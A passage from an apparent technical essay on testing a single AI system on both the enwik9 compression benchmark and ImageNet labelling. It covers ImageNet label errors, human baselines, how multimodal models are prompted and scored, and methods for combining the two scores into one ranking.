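A classifier could learn to predict wrong labels from its training images, which were found and checked in the same way as the validation images and contain many of the same mistakes. For example, both sets include tigers labelled "tiger cat". A classifier that learns which pictures tend to get which wrong label will score better on the original labels than one that has only learned what the animals look like.

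Tsipras and colleagues found evidence of a similar habit in other classifiers. In a sample of 10,000 validation images, 2,156 contained more than one object, and in 650 of those most people thought the main object was something other than the labelled one. The classifiers still chose the labelled object much more often than if they had picked one of the objects at random. When a picture showed a soldier in a pickelhaube, the spiked Prussian helmet, people tended to name the military uniform, while the classifiers named the helmet. Pictures found by searching for the helmet often include a uniform, but pictures found by searching for uniforms seldom include that helmet, so "pickelhaube" is the better guess at the label.

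EVA-02's agreement with false labels could have other explanations. A sidewinder looks so much like a horned viper that a classifier could confuse them without having learned anything about the dataset's errors. In some pictures, EVA-02 may have correctly named an object that the annotators thought too inconspicuous to label. Researchers could test this by training a model of the same design on corrected labels and counting how often it still gave the false ones. If the agreement mostly disappeared, EVA-02 would be more likely to have learned the dataset's errors.

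### The mistakes that remain

Guo looked at the 1,892 images that 66 supervised classifiers all get wrong. Among those with a definite annotation, 61% have a wrong label and 26% have a correct label but contain several labelled objects. Only 11% are correctly labelled pictures of one class of object that none of the classifiers could name.

These are the hardest cases for the whole group, and individual systems still make many real mistakes. *When does dough become a bagel?*, a 2022 review of the best classifiers' remaining errors, concluded that nearly half were not errors, but that 40% were obviously wrong to human reviewers. Near the top of the scale, a one-point gain could therefore come from better recognition or from better guesses about the labels, and there is no way to tell which from the accuracy figure alone.

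Wrong labels also affect tests derived from ImageNet. Researchers often make a harder test by keeping only the pictures that existing classifiers get wrong, and these are more likely to be mislabelled. In one such test, ImageNet-Hard, Guo found that 32% of the pictures taken from ImageNet have no correct label among the accepted answers. Correcting the answers for these pictures changed the best model's accuracy by only about one point and moved the top ten models by at most two places.

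Volkov and colleagues estimated how many labels are wrong in six tests derived from ImageNet, using pictures on which GPT-5.4 and SigLIP2-g gave the same answer. On ImageNet itself, these shared answers were wrong 4.7% of the time. On ImageNetV2, which has newer photographs, they contradicted the label 11.2% of the time, and the researchers attributed the excess to at least 436 wrong labels among its 10,000 images. For ImageNet-Sketch, which contains drawings, they estimated 2,861 wrong labels among 50,889 images. The method assumes that the two models are as reliable on the derived tests as on ImageNet. That is doubtful for drawings, and for ImageNet-A, whose makers chose photographs that a classifier got wrong. The method gives an error rate of at least 5.8% for ImageNet-A, while a human annotator working for Guo put it at about 10%, no worse than ImageNet's own.

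### Crops, drawings and visible text

Volkov and colleagues also cut out every object their annotators had boxed and tested the systems on the 96,051 pieces. Each piece had little or no background, and many were small.

| System | Change on the largest object in each picture | Change on every object | Accuracy on every object |
|---|---|---|---|
| EVA-02 | −10.8 points | −33.5 points | 58.0% |
| SigLIP2-g | −6.8 points | −17.6 points | 71.4% |
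| Gemma 4 | −5.6 points | −15.7 points | 59.7% |

EVA-02 loses so much accuracy that it ends up slightly behind Gemma 4, which was about 16 points less accurate on whole pictures. Much of the loss comes from small objects, since EVA-02 loses only about a third as much when each picture is cropped to its largest object. Even then, it loses nearly twice as much as Gemma 4. Volkov and colleagues suggest that supervised classifiers lose more accuracy because they were trained on whole pictures, while the multimodal models were trained on more varied material.

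Using the background can be reasonable, since people sometimes need it too. Two of the photographs show white cream on skin, which is probably sunscreen in the one with a beach and body paint in the one with a festival. But a system that relies heavily on the background may do badly when an object appears somewhere unusual. A high score on whole pictures doesn't reveal this weakness, because ImageNet's objects mostly appear where people would expect them.

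The annotators marked 410 single-class pictures in which the object was a toy, a drawing, a sculpture or another imitation. Every system did worse on these than on single-class pictures in general. EfficientNetV2, a supervised classifier, lost 9.8 points and EVA-02 lost 4.2, while the three multimodal models lost between 1.3 and 2.3. The multimodal models' small losses could be due to chance, since there were only 410 pictures. EVA-02 was still the most accurate system on these pictures, at 87.3%.

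Another 284 pictures show objects that can be identified only by reading text on them, such as a plain container with "face powder" written on the side. Qwen3-VL scored 15.6 points higher on these than on single-class pictures in general, and GPT-5.4 scored 9.5 points higher. EfficientNetV2 scored 6.7 points lower, though EVA-02 scored 3.9 points higher. Fewer than 1% of the single-class pictures depend on reading, so the multimodal models' skill at it has little effect on their average ImageNet accuracy.

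### What "better than human" meant

The usual figure for human performance on ImageNet is a top-5 error of 5.1%, and it comes from one person. Russakovsky and colleagues tested two people in 2014. Both practised on validation images first, because untrained people found the task extremely hard. For each test image, they then chose up to five of the 1,000 category names, each shown with thirteen example photographs. The first person practised on 500 images, labelled 1,500 and had the 5.1% error rate. The second practised on 100, labelled 258 and had an error rate of 12.0%.

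GoogLeNet, the winning classifier that year, had an error rate of 6.8% on the first person's images. Its mistakes differed from the person's. About 37% of the person's errors came from confusing similar species or breeds, and another 24% from not realising that the right class was on the list. GoogLeNet had more trouble than the person with small or thin objects and with colour-filtered photographs.

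In February 2015, *Delving Deep into Rectifiers* reported a classifier with a top-5 error of 4.94%, and described it as the first to surpass humans on this challenge. The human error of 5.1% came from one person labelling a sample of 1,500 images. A sample that size has a margin of error of about 1.1 points either way, so a lead of 0.16 points was no evidence that the classifier was better than even that person. The paper cautioned that the result did not mean machines were better at recognising objects in general. The textbook *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) names a later classifier, ResNet, which had an error of 3.57%, as the first to beat the human figure. By 2017 the winning classifier's error was 2.25%, clearly below 5.1%. But when Russakovsky and colleagues counted an image as correct if either of their two people had labelled it correctly, the human error was 2.4% on the 204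 images that both had labelled.

Shankar and colleagues trained five members of their own team for a more thorough test. The five practised on images outside the test and received immediate feedback on groups they found difficult, such as terriers, monkeys and stingrays. They wrote a guide to 431 of the classes and got help with dogs from an experienced dog-show judge. Each then labelled 2,000 pictures, half from ImageNet and half from ImageNetV2, with 100 example photographs for every class. This took about 36 hours. They gave one answer per picture, and any valid label counted as correct.

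| ImageNet pictures | All classes | The 590 classes of objects |
|---|---|---|
| Five trained people | 91.9% to 97.3% | 97.0% to 99.1% |
| Best classifier tested, 2020 | 95.5% | 95.0% |
| ResNet-50, an older classifier | 84.2% | 82.5% |

Three of the five people beat the best classifier overall, and all five beat it on pictures of objects. Of the ten pictures that all five people mislabelled, nine showed dogs and one showed a monkey. Most of the 27 pictures that every classifier mislabelled showed objects.

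Three of the people had seen the test images while reviewing labels, and then avoided them for six months. Memory is unlikely to explain the result, because the other two had never seen the images and also scored above the best classifier, though one did so by only 0.2 points.

Classifiers have improved since 2020. Volkov and colleagues tested EVA-02 on the 20,000 ImageNet pictures from which the human test was drawn, and it scored 96.3% on Shankar and colleagues' labels. It beat four of the five people and was about one point below the best. The comparison is slightly unfair to EVA-02, because reviewers checked the people's answers and accepted any valid ones, while a new system gets no credit for a valid label that nobody had proposed by 2020. GPT-5.4 scored 78.2% on the same labels, well below all five people.

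A specialist model can therefore match well-trained people at choosing from this list, and it beats people who haven't studied the list by a wide margin. Much of its advantage over untrained people comes from having learned what the classes are and how to tell dog breeds apart.

### Recognition and the names on the list

Animals make up 410 of the 1,000 classes, so they account for about two-fifths of the score. *Bugs in the Data* (2022) examined the 269 classes of wild animals with the help of ecologists. It found that 11.5% of these classes had no clear definition and 11.9% overlapped with others, and it reports that ImageNet's builders consulted no wildlife experts. Someone who can describe a lizard accurately and pick it out again the next day has recognised it in the ordinary sense, but scores nothing on ImageNet without naming the species.

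If the laboratory's system scored 78%, the outside tester would need to know why it got the other 22% wrong. It might have failed to recognise things, not known their names, or given true answers that didn't match the labels. The new labels fix most of the last problem, but GPT-5.4 still scores well below EVA-02, at 80.9% against 96.9%, on the 28,685 pictures with one valid class and a correct original label. Unfamiliar names could explain some of this difference, and so could the way testers turn a multimodal model's free-text answers into class names.

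Shankar and colleagues recommend reporting separate scores for dogs, other animals and objects. If the laboratory's system did well on objects and badly on dogs, as the five people did, the tester could reasonably suspect that it lacked specialist vocabulary. Low scores on teapots and umbrellas would be more worrying, because nearly everyone knows what those are called.

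## Running one system on both benchmarks

The outside tester also has to decide what counts as running the same system on both benchmarks. A company may sell several models under one name, and an AI agent can write new programs during the test. The claim that "one system" did well on both enwik9 and ImageNet could mean at least five things, and what deserves credit for the results is different in each case.

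### Five meanings of "one system"

| What the two tests have in common | Example | What the scores describe |
|---|---|---|
| The same weights and interface | A multimodal model that predicts the text and names the photographs | The trained model |
| The same architecture, trained separately for each test | One Transformer trained on text and another trained on labelled pictures | The architecture and the two training recipes |
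| The same learning algorithm, untrained at the start of each test | A program that learns from enwik9 as it compresses it, and from ImageNet's training images before labelling new ones | The learning algorithm |
| A program that passes each task to a specialist | A script that sends text to fx2-cmix and photographs to EVA-02 | The two specialists |
| An agent that builds a specialist for each test | A coding agent that writes a compressor and trains a classifier | The specialists, and indirectly the agent |

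The claim that one architecture works on both benchmarks is weak, because some of the best specialist systems already share one. EVA-02, which labels images, and the network inside nncp, which predicts text, are both Transformers, but they have no weights in common and neither can do the other's task.

A learning algorithm that started untrained and did well on both tests would be more impressive, because its programmer could have stored little knowledge of either in advance. Some programs come close to this on text. *tufazip* (Tommy He, 2026) describes a Transformer that took second place on Mahoney's leaderboard in September with a total of 105,388,353 bytes, about 1.9 million fewer than nncp, the leader in March. The program starts from a small pretrained network stored in 4.33 MB, or 4% of the total. It copies that network's two layers into twelve, which then learn separately as the program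 encodes the file. The decoder rebuilds the full network's 163 million parameters by repeating the learning, as nncp's does. The score therefore comes mostly from the learning procedure, with some help from the pretrained network.

A script that chooses between specialist programs could match the best result on each benchmark, even though the script itself can only tell text from photographs. A tester can detect this by deleting the image classifier and running the text benchmark again. If the text score is the same to the last byte, the text and image scores came from two separate systems.

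Multimodal models partly fail this check as well. Qwen3-VL joins an image encoder from the SigLIP 2 family to a language model, and the encoder is not used for Wikipedia text. In their 2026 study of multimodal models, Kisel and colleagues also tested a standalone SigLIP 2 model with the same type of encoder. It matched 83.3% of the original labels for 625 ImageNet classes, while Qwen3-VL's best result was 68.7%. The comparison is rough, because Qwen3-VL's developers may have changed the encoder during training, but the complete model seems to name pictures less accurately than one of its components can. It is still reasonable to treat Qwen3-VL as one system, because its language model has to turn the encoder's output into a name using the same weights that would predict enwik9.

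### When an agent builds the program

In 2026 ml-intern-explorers, a group on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, set up a project in which AI agents work together to compress enwik8. According to the project's instructions, *Hutter Prize (100MB)*, each agent registers the language model it runs on and the software that operates it. The agent reads what the others have tried, posts a plan before each experiment and reports the result afterwards, even if the experiment failed.

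As on Mahoney's leaderboard, the score includes the size of the zipped decompressor, which has to restore enwik8 without a network connection or outside data. An agent therefore can't use its own language model to predict the text unless it fits the model's weights into the entry. The score instead measures a separate, much smaller program that the agent has to write.

The agent deserves some of the credit, as a person who wrote a good compressor would, but how much depends on where it started. The instructions list cmix at 14,623,723 bytes on enwik8, nncp at 14,915,298, and the last enwik8 winner of the Hutter Prize at 15,284,944. An agent that downloaded cmix and ran it would equal the best of these without having any ideas of its own. The sample entry in the instructions totals 19,783,461 bytes and consists of an existing compressor, zpaq, and a 39-line script to run it, so nearly all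 the credit for that score should go to zpaq's programmer.

The same problem would arise with ImageNet, since an agent with internet access could download EVA-02. A tester could instead measure how much an agent improves on the best program it was given within a fixed amount of time and computing power.

Collaboration makes it harder to tell who deserves credit for a result. The Hugging Face project encourages agents to build on one another's work. In Parameter Golf, OpenAI highlighted an entry that combined improvements from at least two earlier ones and then added its own changes. To measure what one agent can do, a tester would have to run it alone and record any human help.

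### DeepMind's test on text, pictures and speech

The best-known test of the same weights on both Wikipedia and ImageNet data is a 2023 study by Delétang and colleagues. They measured how far Chinchilla, a language model, could compress a gigabyte each of enwik9, ImageNet pictures and recorded speech.

Chinchilla could process only about 10 kilobytes at a time, so the researchers split all the data into 2,048-byte pieces and compressed each one separately. Each image piece was a greyscale patch of 32 by 64 pixels, with one byte for the brightness of each pixel. They joined the rows end to end, so a pixel was no longer next to the one below it. The gigabyte of image data consisted of 488,821 patches.

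A language model takes characters as input, so the researchers halved each pixel's brightness value to fit the range of the 128 standard characters. They stored the bit lost in halving without compressing it, and these stored bits alone take up 12.5% of the original size. Chinchilla could compress only the other seven bits of each pixel, so its results are better than they look.

The table gives compressed size as a percentage of the original. The last column adds the model's weights, as a two-part code would.

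| Compressor | Text | Picture patches | Speech | Text, with weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gzip, on the whole file | 32.3% | 70.7% | 36.4% | 32.3% |
| LZMA2, on the whole file | 23.0% | 57.9% | 29.9% | 23.0% |
| PNG, an image format, on the whole file | 42.9% | 58.5% | 32.2% | 42.9% |
| Transformer with 3.2 million parameters | 17.0% | 215.8% | 228.2% | 17.7% |
| Chinchilla, 1 billion parameters | 11.3% | 62.2% | 24.9% | 211.3% |
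| Chinchilla, 70 billion parameters | 8.3% | 48.0% | 21.0% | 14,008.3% |

The small Transformer had trained only on enwik8, which is Wikipedia text, so it gave the actual pixel values very low probabilities. As a result, it used about 17 bits to encode each 8-bit pixel, more than twice the space needed to store the patches uncompressed.

Chinchilla's training data was also text, from websites, books and computer code, yet it did much better. Its weights didn't change during the test, so it must have learned the patterns of each patch from the part it had already processed, which researchers call in-context learning. After a few rows, for example, a model could start to predict that each value will be close to the one before. On random data, which has no patterns, Chinchilla's output was slightly larger than the original.

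This is good evidence that a model trained on text can predict other kinds of data. The comparison with PNG is less impressive than it sounds, because PNG, though designed for images, did slightly worse on these patches than LZMA2, a general-purpose compressor. Chinchilla's 8.3% on enwik9 is 83 million bytes, but the result can't go on Mahoney's leaderboard, because it leaves out 140 GB of weights and Chinchilla had trained on Wikipedia.

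For the largest model, the paper's abstract gives 43.4% for the patches and 16.4% for speech, both exactly 4.6 percentage points below the figures in the table. Delétang and colleagues don't explain the difference. A misprint would be unlikely to produce the same gap twice, so they may have changed one step of the calculation and updated only one of the two places. The largest model beats the specialised formats on either set of figures.

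### From pixels to names

None of these results involved naming anything. A patch has 2,048 pixels, about 1.4% of a photograph 500 pixels wide and 290 high, and many patches would show only grass, sky or part of a wall. Even when a patch shows fur, a model can largely predict the next pixel's brightness from its neighbours without identifying the animal.

Delétang and colleagues also gave Chinchilla the left half of each row of a photograph and had it generate the right half. The results were incoherent, though less noisy than gzip's. The model treated each row separately, so it had little chance of continuing a shape from one row to the next.

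OpenAI's Image GPT (2020) shows how much a network can learn about objects by predicting pixels. OpenAI trained a Transformer on shrunken photographs, without labels, to predict each pixel from the earlier ones. OpenAI then froze the network and trained a very simple classifier on ImageNet's labelled pictures, using the network's internal activity as input. The largest version reached a top-1 accuracy of about 72%.

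A simple classifier could not have done this from raw pixels, so the network must have learned to separate many of the classes while learning to predict. But predicting pixels could not teach it the names of those classes, such as "whippet". The names came from more than a million labelled pictures, and the score measures the network and the added classifier together. EVA-02 is also far more accurate, at about 90%. Pixel prediction is therefore no substitute for the labelling task, and a joint test needs a system that can produce the names.

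### How a text model labels a picture

Kisel and colleagues compared three ways of getting an ImageNet class name from a multimodal model.

With open answers, the model names the object in its own words, after seeing a few examples of how specific to be. A text encoder, which turns text into a list of numbers, then finds the class name closest in meaning to the answer. With multiple choice, the model picks from four names, one of which is correct. In the third format, the model picks from all 1,000 names, which are listed in the prompt.

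The table shows the results with open answers and with the full list, for 31,250 pictures scored against the original labels. Under strict scoring, an answer that isn't on the list counts as wrong. Under lenient scoring, the text encoder replaces it with the nearest name on the list.

| Model | Open answers | Full list, strict | Full list, lenient | Answers not on the list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
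| GPT-4o | 70.9% | 75.4% | 76.4% | 5.3% |
| Qwen3-VL | 68.7% | 63.9% | 66.7% | 10.5% |
| InternVL3.5 | 59.2% | 64.1% | 64.3% | 0.9% |
| LLaVA-OneVision | 62.0% | 43.4% | 52.7% | 26.8% |

The format changes the ranking as well as the scores. InternVL3.5 is last with open answers but narrowly beats Qwen3-VL under strict scoring. LLaVA-OneVision loses almost 19 points when it has to use the list, partly because more than a quarter of its answers aren't on the list. GPT-5.4's 72.5% in the later study by Volkov and colleagues came from open answers, so a different format might have raised or lowered it by several points.

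Multiple choice gives much higher scores. On a sample of 625 pictures, GPT-4o chose the labelled class 99.6% of the time when the three wrong options were random, 90.7% when they were classes that EVA-02 often confuses with the right one, and 74.7% when it had the full list of 1,000 names. A model can rule out "teapot", "canoe" and "manhole cover" without being able to identify a terrier's breed. Multiple-choice results therefore aren't comparable with those of a classifier, which always chooses from the full list.

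Answers outside the list aren't always mistakes. For one photograph, GPT-4o answered "seagull", which is not an ImageNet class. The original label was "breakwater", and the new annotations were "albatross" and "mountain". Strict scoring treats "seagull" the same as an answer unrelated to the picture. Lenient scoring gives the model a second chance, which turned about 39% of Qwen3-VL's answers outside the list into correct ones.

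But the text encoder is another model, and the researchers used whichever one worked best for each system, which was SigLIP 2's for GPT-4o and one from the Qwen family for Qwen3-VL. The score therefore depends partly on the encoder and how it was chosen.

A tester can avoid the encoder by calculating the probability the model gives each of the 1,000 names and choosing the most probable. An earlier group did something similar by restricting the model's output to names on the list. Scoring every name is the closest format to the enwik9 task because both use the model's token probabilities, but Kisel and colleagues put it at 1,000 times slower than letting the model write one answer.

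Smaller details of the request also affect the score. LLaVA-OneVision scored 42.6% on the 625 pictures when each request contained one picture, and 27.2% when it contained ten. It scored 7.7% when it had to answer with a class number instead of a name. GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 75.8% to 86.0% when all ten pictures in a request came from the same class, because it tended to give them all the same label. A tester who sends the pictures in the order of their class folders could accidentally inflate the score this way.

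### How to get a code length from a chatbot

To score a model on enwik9, the tester needs the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next. Commercial services may return only the generated text or the probabilities of a few likely tokens. Even at DeepMind, Delétang and colleagues could get probabilities for only the 100 most likely tokens at each step from their large models. They rescaled those probabilities to add up to 1, so every other token had a probability of zero and could not be encoded.

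A working compressor would need a way to encode tokens outside the top 100. It could reserve a probability of 0.001 for "none of these" and then send the token's number in the 32,000-entry vocabulary. Each such token would take about 25 bits. If one token in a thousand needed this, it would add about 0.8 million bytes over 250 million tokens, less than 1% of Chinchilla's total. Missing probabilities are a much more serious problem when a service reveals only five or none.

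*Llamazip* (Dréano, Molloy and Murphy, 2025) describes a compressor that needs no probabilities. Meta's language model Llama 3 predicts each token, and the compressor stores only the number of consecutive correct predictions and the tokens the model failed to predict. It averaged 2.07 bits per character on three works published after Llama 3's release, while LLMZip, which used its model's probabilities, had reached 0.84 on a new book. The comparison is rough because the models and books were different. But Llamazip was bound to do worse, because without probabilities it saves no space when the correct token was the model's close second choice.

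Chat training can also make a model worse at predicting enwik9. Developers usually start with a base model, trained only to predict text, and train it further on conversations and people's preferences among its answers. This moves probability towards the words a helpful assistant would write. If a base model gave "abolished" a probability of 0.10 in the article on anarchism and the chatbot gave it 0.02, the word would take 2.3 more bits to encode. The service may also insert a marker for the start of the user's turn, so the model processes the article as a message to answer rather than a text to continue.

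The base model would probably do better on enwik9 and the chatbot on ImageNet. They have different weights, so using each for its better task would test two related models. A fair test of one system has to use the chatbot for both and accept a longer code length on enwik9.

Decoding also requires exactly the same probabilities as encoding. On a shared service, rounding can vary with the number of requests the computer processes together, and the company may update the model between encoding and decoding. Kisel and colleagues left GPT-5 out of their study because continuing problems with its service made reliable testing difficult. Tiny rounding differences hardly affect the calculated code length, so a tester could calculate it for the whole file and check the method by compressing and restoring a short extract on fixed hardware.

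The file is also long. Dréano and colleagues counted 288,204,082 tokens in enwik9 with Llama 3's tokenizer. At an illustrative price of $1 per million tokens, one pass would cost about $288 if the service returned the probability of every token sent to it. If it returned only the probabilities for the next token, each token would need a separate request. Sending 1,000 tokens of context with each request would cost about $288,000 in total.

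Researchers often test only part of the file for this reason. Dréano and colleagues sampled ten batches of 100,000 tokens from across enwik9, or 0.35% of it. *Diffuse to Compress* (2026) compares language-model compressors on the first 10 MB of enwik8, which is the first 1% of enwik9. Sampling across the file is better because the content changes along the way. The opening pages don't represent the long run of nearly identical articles on American towns, and anyone who tunes a program on those opening pages is tuning it on test data.

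### What a fair joint test would fix and disclose

| Part of the test | What to fix beforehand | What to publish with the scores |
|---|---|---|
| System | One version with the same weights for both tests, and no internet access or outside programs | Its name, date and components, and any helper such as a text encoder |
| Text | The exact file, the sampling method, the length of context and any prompt | Bits per byte, the size of the weights, the treatment of missing probabilities and the variation between samples |
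| Photographs | All 50,000 validation images, one per request, with a fixed list of names and a rule for other answers | Accuracy on the original and corrected labels, and the share of refusals and answers not on the list |
| Settings | Choices made on other text and on ImageNet's training images | Every setting tried |
| Earlier exposure | A second test on new text and new photographs | The date when the training data ends, and whether it included Wikipedia or ImageNet |
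| Resources | Hardware and a limit on spending | Running time and total cost |

Two results reported on "enwik9" may not come from the same data. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026) removes the markup and discards short articles, leaving 136,572 articles, so its enwik9 results aren't comparable with those on Mahoney's leaderboard. *STC* (2026), a paper on another compressor, gives the standard file's SHA-256 checksum, which begins with 159b8535. A checksum is a short code calculated from a file's contents, and changing even one byte would almost certainly change it. Before starting, a tester can check that the full checksum of their copy matches the published one.

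Context length needs to be held constant because it can matter more than the choice of compressor. In DeepMind's study, LZMA2 reduced enwik9 to 23.0% of its size when it compressed the whole file at once, but only to 50.0% when it compressed each 2,048-byte piece separately.

Testers should choose their settings before they see the scores. Under the *Rules for the Large Text Compression Benchmark*, the main ranking uses the options that give each program its smallest total size. To compare multimodal models with classifiers, Kisel and colleagues used each multimodal model's better score from the open and full-list formats. In a joint test, picking the best result would favour the system whose tester had tried the most combinations, though it makes sense in a contest for records, where every entrant can do the same.

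The second test, on new material, is needed because earlier exposure to a text can greatly shorten its code length. Llamazip shrank *Alice's Adventures in Wonderland* to a fortieth of its size and *Frankenstein* to a twenty-seventh, but it shrank the three works published after Llama 3's release only to about a quarter. The 2006 Wikipedia articles in enwik9 are likely to compress more like the two novels.

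Delétang and colleagues published two results for the same weights, but both measure compression. Kisel and colleagues published labelling results without code lengths. Neither study therefore gives results for one system on both benchmarks. A tester could get them with Qwen3-VL, which already has labelling scores and only needs to be run over enwik9. Its weights are public, so the tester can read every token probability directly. For a private system, the tester would have to persuade the laboratory that owns it to provide those probabilities.

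## Combining the two results into one comparison

One system dominates another if it does at least as well on both enwik9 and ImageNet and better on at least one. A tester can then rank it higher without deciding how much each test should count. If neither system dominates, the two are unranked.

For example, suppose system A compresses enwik9 to 0.86 bits per byte and labels 91% of the photographs correctly, while system B gets 0.70 bits per byte and 78%. B is better on text and A on photographs, so neither dominates. These numbers are invented, but A's are close to what a script would get by sending text to nncp and photographs to EVA-02, and B's are plausible for a large multimodal model.

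Dominance still depends on what the tester counts in the text score. If B's weights take up 140 GB and the tester includes them, they add 1,120 bits for every byte of enwik9. A is then ahead on both tests and dominates B. Very small leads may also be due to chance. With 50,000 photographs, an accuracy of 90% has a margin of error of about 0.3 percentage points.

### How the scaling decides an average

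A tester who wants a complete ranking could put both results on a scale from 0 to 1 and average them. Uncompressed text takes 8 bits per byte, so one obvious text score is 1 − (bits per byte)/8. Another tester might object that this gives all good systems scores near the top of the scale, and might stretch the range in which they differ. On this second scale, text scores run from 0 at 0.90 bits per byte to 1 at 0.65, and image scores run from 0 at 70% accuracy to 1 at 95%.

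| Invented example | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Text, first scale | 0.89 | 0.91 |
| Photographs, first scale | 0.91 | 0.78 |
| Average, first scale | 0.90 | 0.85 |
| Text, second scale | 0.16 | 0.80 |
| Photographs, second scale | 0.84 | 0.32 |
| Average, second scale | 0.50 | 0.56 |

A leads on the first scale and B on the second, although neither's test results have changed. One percentage point of accuracy counts as much as 0.08 bits per byte on the first scale and 0.01 on the second. A is 13 points ahead on photographs and B is 0.16 bits per byte ahead on text, so they tie when a point counts as much as about 0.012 bits per byte. A leads when a point counts for more than that and B leads when it counts for less, and the two results are no basis for choosing a weight.

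Multiplying the scores instead of adding them removes the units, but the ranking still depends on whether the tester uses accuracy or error rate. B's code length is 1.23 times better than A's, and A's accuracy is 1.17 times better than B's, so B leads. If the tester uses error rates, A's 9% is 2.4 times better than B's 22%, so A leads.

Averaging ranks doesn't settle the comparison either, because the order of A and B can depend on a third system. With only A and B in the test, each has one first place and one second place, so they tie. A third system that gets 0.80 bits per byte on text and 75% on photographs pushes A down to third on text, and B then has the better average rank. One that gets 0.88 and 85% pushes B down to third on photographs, and A has the better average rank.

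*The Artificial Intelligence Quotient (AIQ)* (Pereyda and Holder, 2025) argues that benchmark suites usually weight their tests evenly or subjectively, and that this encourages developers to target whichever tests raise the total most. On the first scale, one more point on ImageNet raises the total as much as shrinking enwik9 by another 10 million bytes, which is more than five times what Orav and Knoll saved with their 2024 record. A developer trying to raise the total would therefore do better to work on ImageNet than on the text.

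### Bits as the common unit

Both tests can be scored in bits, but the choice of scale still matters because the labels would add very little to the total. A system can encode a label in the same way as a character of text. If all 1,000 classes are equally likely, each label takes 9.97 bits, and the full set takes about 62 KB. This is 0.06% of the 105 million bytes that tufazip, one of the best enwik9 programs, needs for the text.

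A perfect labeller would therefore reduce the joint total by at most 62 KB. Improving the enwik9 score by 0.0005 bits per byte would save the same amount, and Orav and Knoll's record saved nearly thirty times as much.

For the two invented systems, the text result dominates the total. If each system gives its first choice a probability equal to its accuracy and divides the rest equally among the other 999 classes, A needs an average of 1.33 bits per label and B needs 2.95, or about 8 KB and 18 KB for the whole set. B saves 20 million bytes on text, about 2,000 times the 10 KB that A saves on photographs, so B would win even if it labelled the photographs at random.

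Bits measure how much data a system has to reproduce, which is a poor guide to how hard the data is to work out. Telling two breeds of terrier apart takes a lot of learning, but the answer is only one of 1,000 names, which takes about 10 bits to record. The total also depends on how much data the benchmarks' designers happened to include. ImageNet would need about 85 million test photographs for its labels to take up as much space as the compressed enwik9 text.

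If the comparison counted the pictures as well as their labels, the pictures would outweigh the text, and the test would mostly measure pixel prediction. If each photograph were 500 pixels wide and 290 high, in greyscale, the set would take up 7.25 GB. The general-purpose compressor LZMA2 reduced DeepMind's picture patches to 57.9% of their original size. At that rate, the set would compress to about 4.2 GB, some forty times the size of the compressed text.

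Pereyda and Holder used MNIST, a set of small pictures of handwritten digits, to show that information differs from difficulty. When they added copies of the same 50,000 pictures to the set, their measure of its information content rose in proportion to the number of copies, though the task was no harder. In another experiment, they increased gravity to make a simulated pole harder to balance, and the measured information fell.

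### Legg and Hutter's measure

Legg and Hutter's definition of intelligence, the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, comes with a formula that gives every environment a weight. In the notation of Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, it is:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(μ, π), summed over every environment μ in the set E

- π is the agent, and Υ(π) is its universal intelligence.
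- E contains every environment that a computer could simulate, provided the total reward on offer is limited.
- K(μ) is the Kolmogorov complexity of the environment, the length in bits of the shortest program that simulates it.
- V(μ, π) is the total reward the agent can expect to collect there.

Simpler environments get more weight. One with a 10-bit program has a weight of 1/1,024, and one with a 20-bit program has a weight of about 1/1,000,000. Legg and Hutter chose these weights to favour agents that prefer simple explanations.

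A tester could turn each benchmark into an environment. For ImageNet, the agent would see a photograph, answer with a class name and receive 1/50,000 of a point if it was right. For enwik9, it would give probabilities for the next character and receive a higher reward the more probability it gave to the correct one. But a program that simulates either environment has to contain or regenerate the data. For enwik9, the shortest known programs are about 843 million bits long, so unless a much shorter one exists, its weight is around 2^(−843,000,000). The weight of ImageNet would be even smaller because it contains gigabytes of pixels.

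Perfect scores on both would therefore add almost nothing to Υ. That is reasonable for an agent that has memorised the two datasets and can do nothing else. If an agent does well because of skills that also work elsewhere, those skills raise its Υ through its performance in other environments, which the tester hasn't run. The two scores could still be indirect evidence of such skills, but the strength of that evidence can't be calculated from the formula.

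It also can't sensibly settle whether A or B is ahead, because the answer depends on how many photographs the tester includes. If the tester keeps only these two terms of the sum, the text has almost all the weight and B leads. But if the tester cuts ImageNet to 1,000 photographs, they compress to about 84 MB, less than the text, so they get almost all the weight and A leads.

### The reference machine and random environments

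Nobody can calculate Υ exactly, because no program can compute K for every environment. Υ also depends on the reference machine, the programming language in which the tester measures program length. The choice of language hardly affects the complexity of a large file, but this formula uses complexity as an exponent, so a 100-bit translator between two languages could change an environment's weight by a factor of 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰.

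Legg and Veness acknowledge that there is no standard choice of reference machine. A language like Lisp, which is built around lists, would give large weights to environments that are easy to describe with lists, because their programs would be short. A language like Prolog would give more weight to environments based on logical rules. They note that AIXI, Hutter's ideal agent, would score highly on any reference machine if it could practise first. But they add that the choice matters for limited agents and can cause serious problems in the worst case, as Bill Hibbard argued in 2009.

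They approximated the measure by testing agents on random programs, much as Mahoney did for compressors in the Generic Compression Benchmark. They called the result the Algorithmic Intelligence Quotient:

1. Pick program symbols at random until the program ends. Each extra bit halves the chance of drawing a particular program, so short programs turn up more often and the tester doesn't need to calculate any weights.
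2. Run the program as an environment, with rewards between −100 and +100. Discard it if it takes more than 1,000 computing steps to respond to an action.
3. Repeat with many programs and average the agent's rewards.

Legg and Veness used BF, a language with eight instructions, and added a ninth that produces random values. They also ran each program a second time with the rewards reversed, so an agent that acts at random should score about zero. The test runs on an ordinary computer, but it still depends on the choice of BF. In practice, it will also never sample an environment as complex as an encyclopedia or a collection of photographs. Pereyda and Holder add that a random program is mostly meaningless as a task, so a low score doesn't show what an agent is bad at.

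### The Artificial Intelligence Quotient

Pereyda and Holder's own measure, which has a confusingly similar name, starts from existing tests. It places each test at a point in a space, using two measurements:

- Complexity is the test's distance from the origin. The researchers train many neural networks of different sizes, find the smallest that reaches each level of performance, and add up those sizes over the whole range.
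- Dissimilarity is the distance between two tests. The researchers train networks on mixtures of the two and measure how far performance departs from a straight line between the results on each test alone.

They then multiply each point's distance from the origin by the system's score on that test, from 0 to 1. The system's Artificial Intelligence Quotient (AIQ) is the volume of the smallest convex shape that contains the origin and all the resulting points. Adding a near-copy of an existing test hardly changes the shape, so developers gain little from a suite full of similar tests.

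With only two tests, the shape is a triangle. If the tests have complexities c₁ and c₂ and the system scores v₁ and v₂, the triangle's area is:

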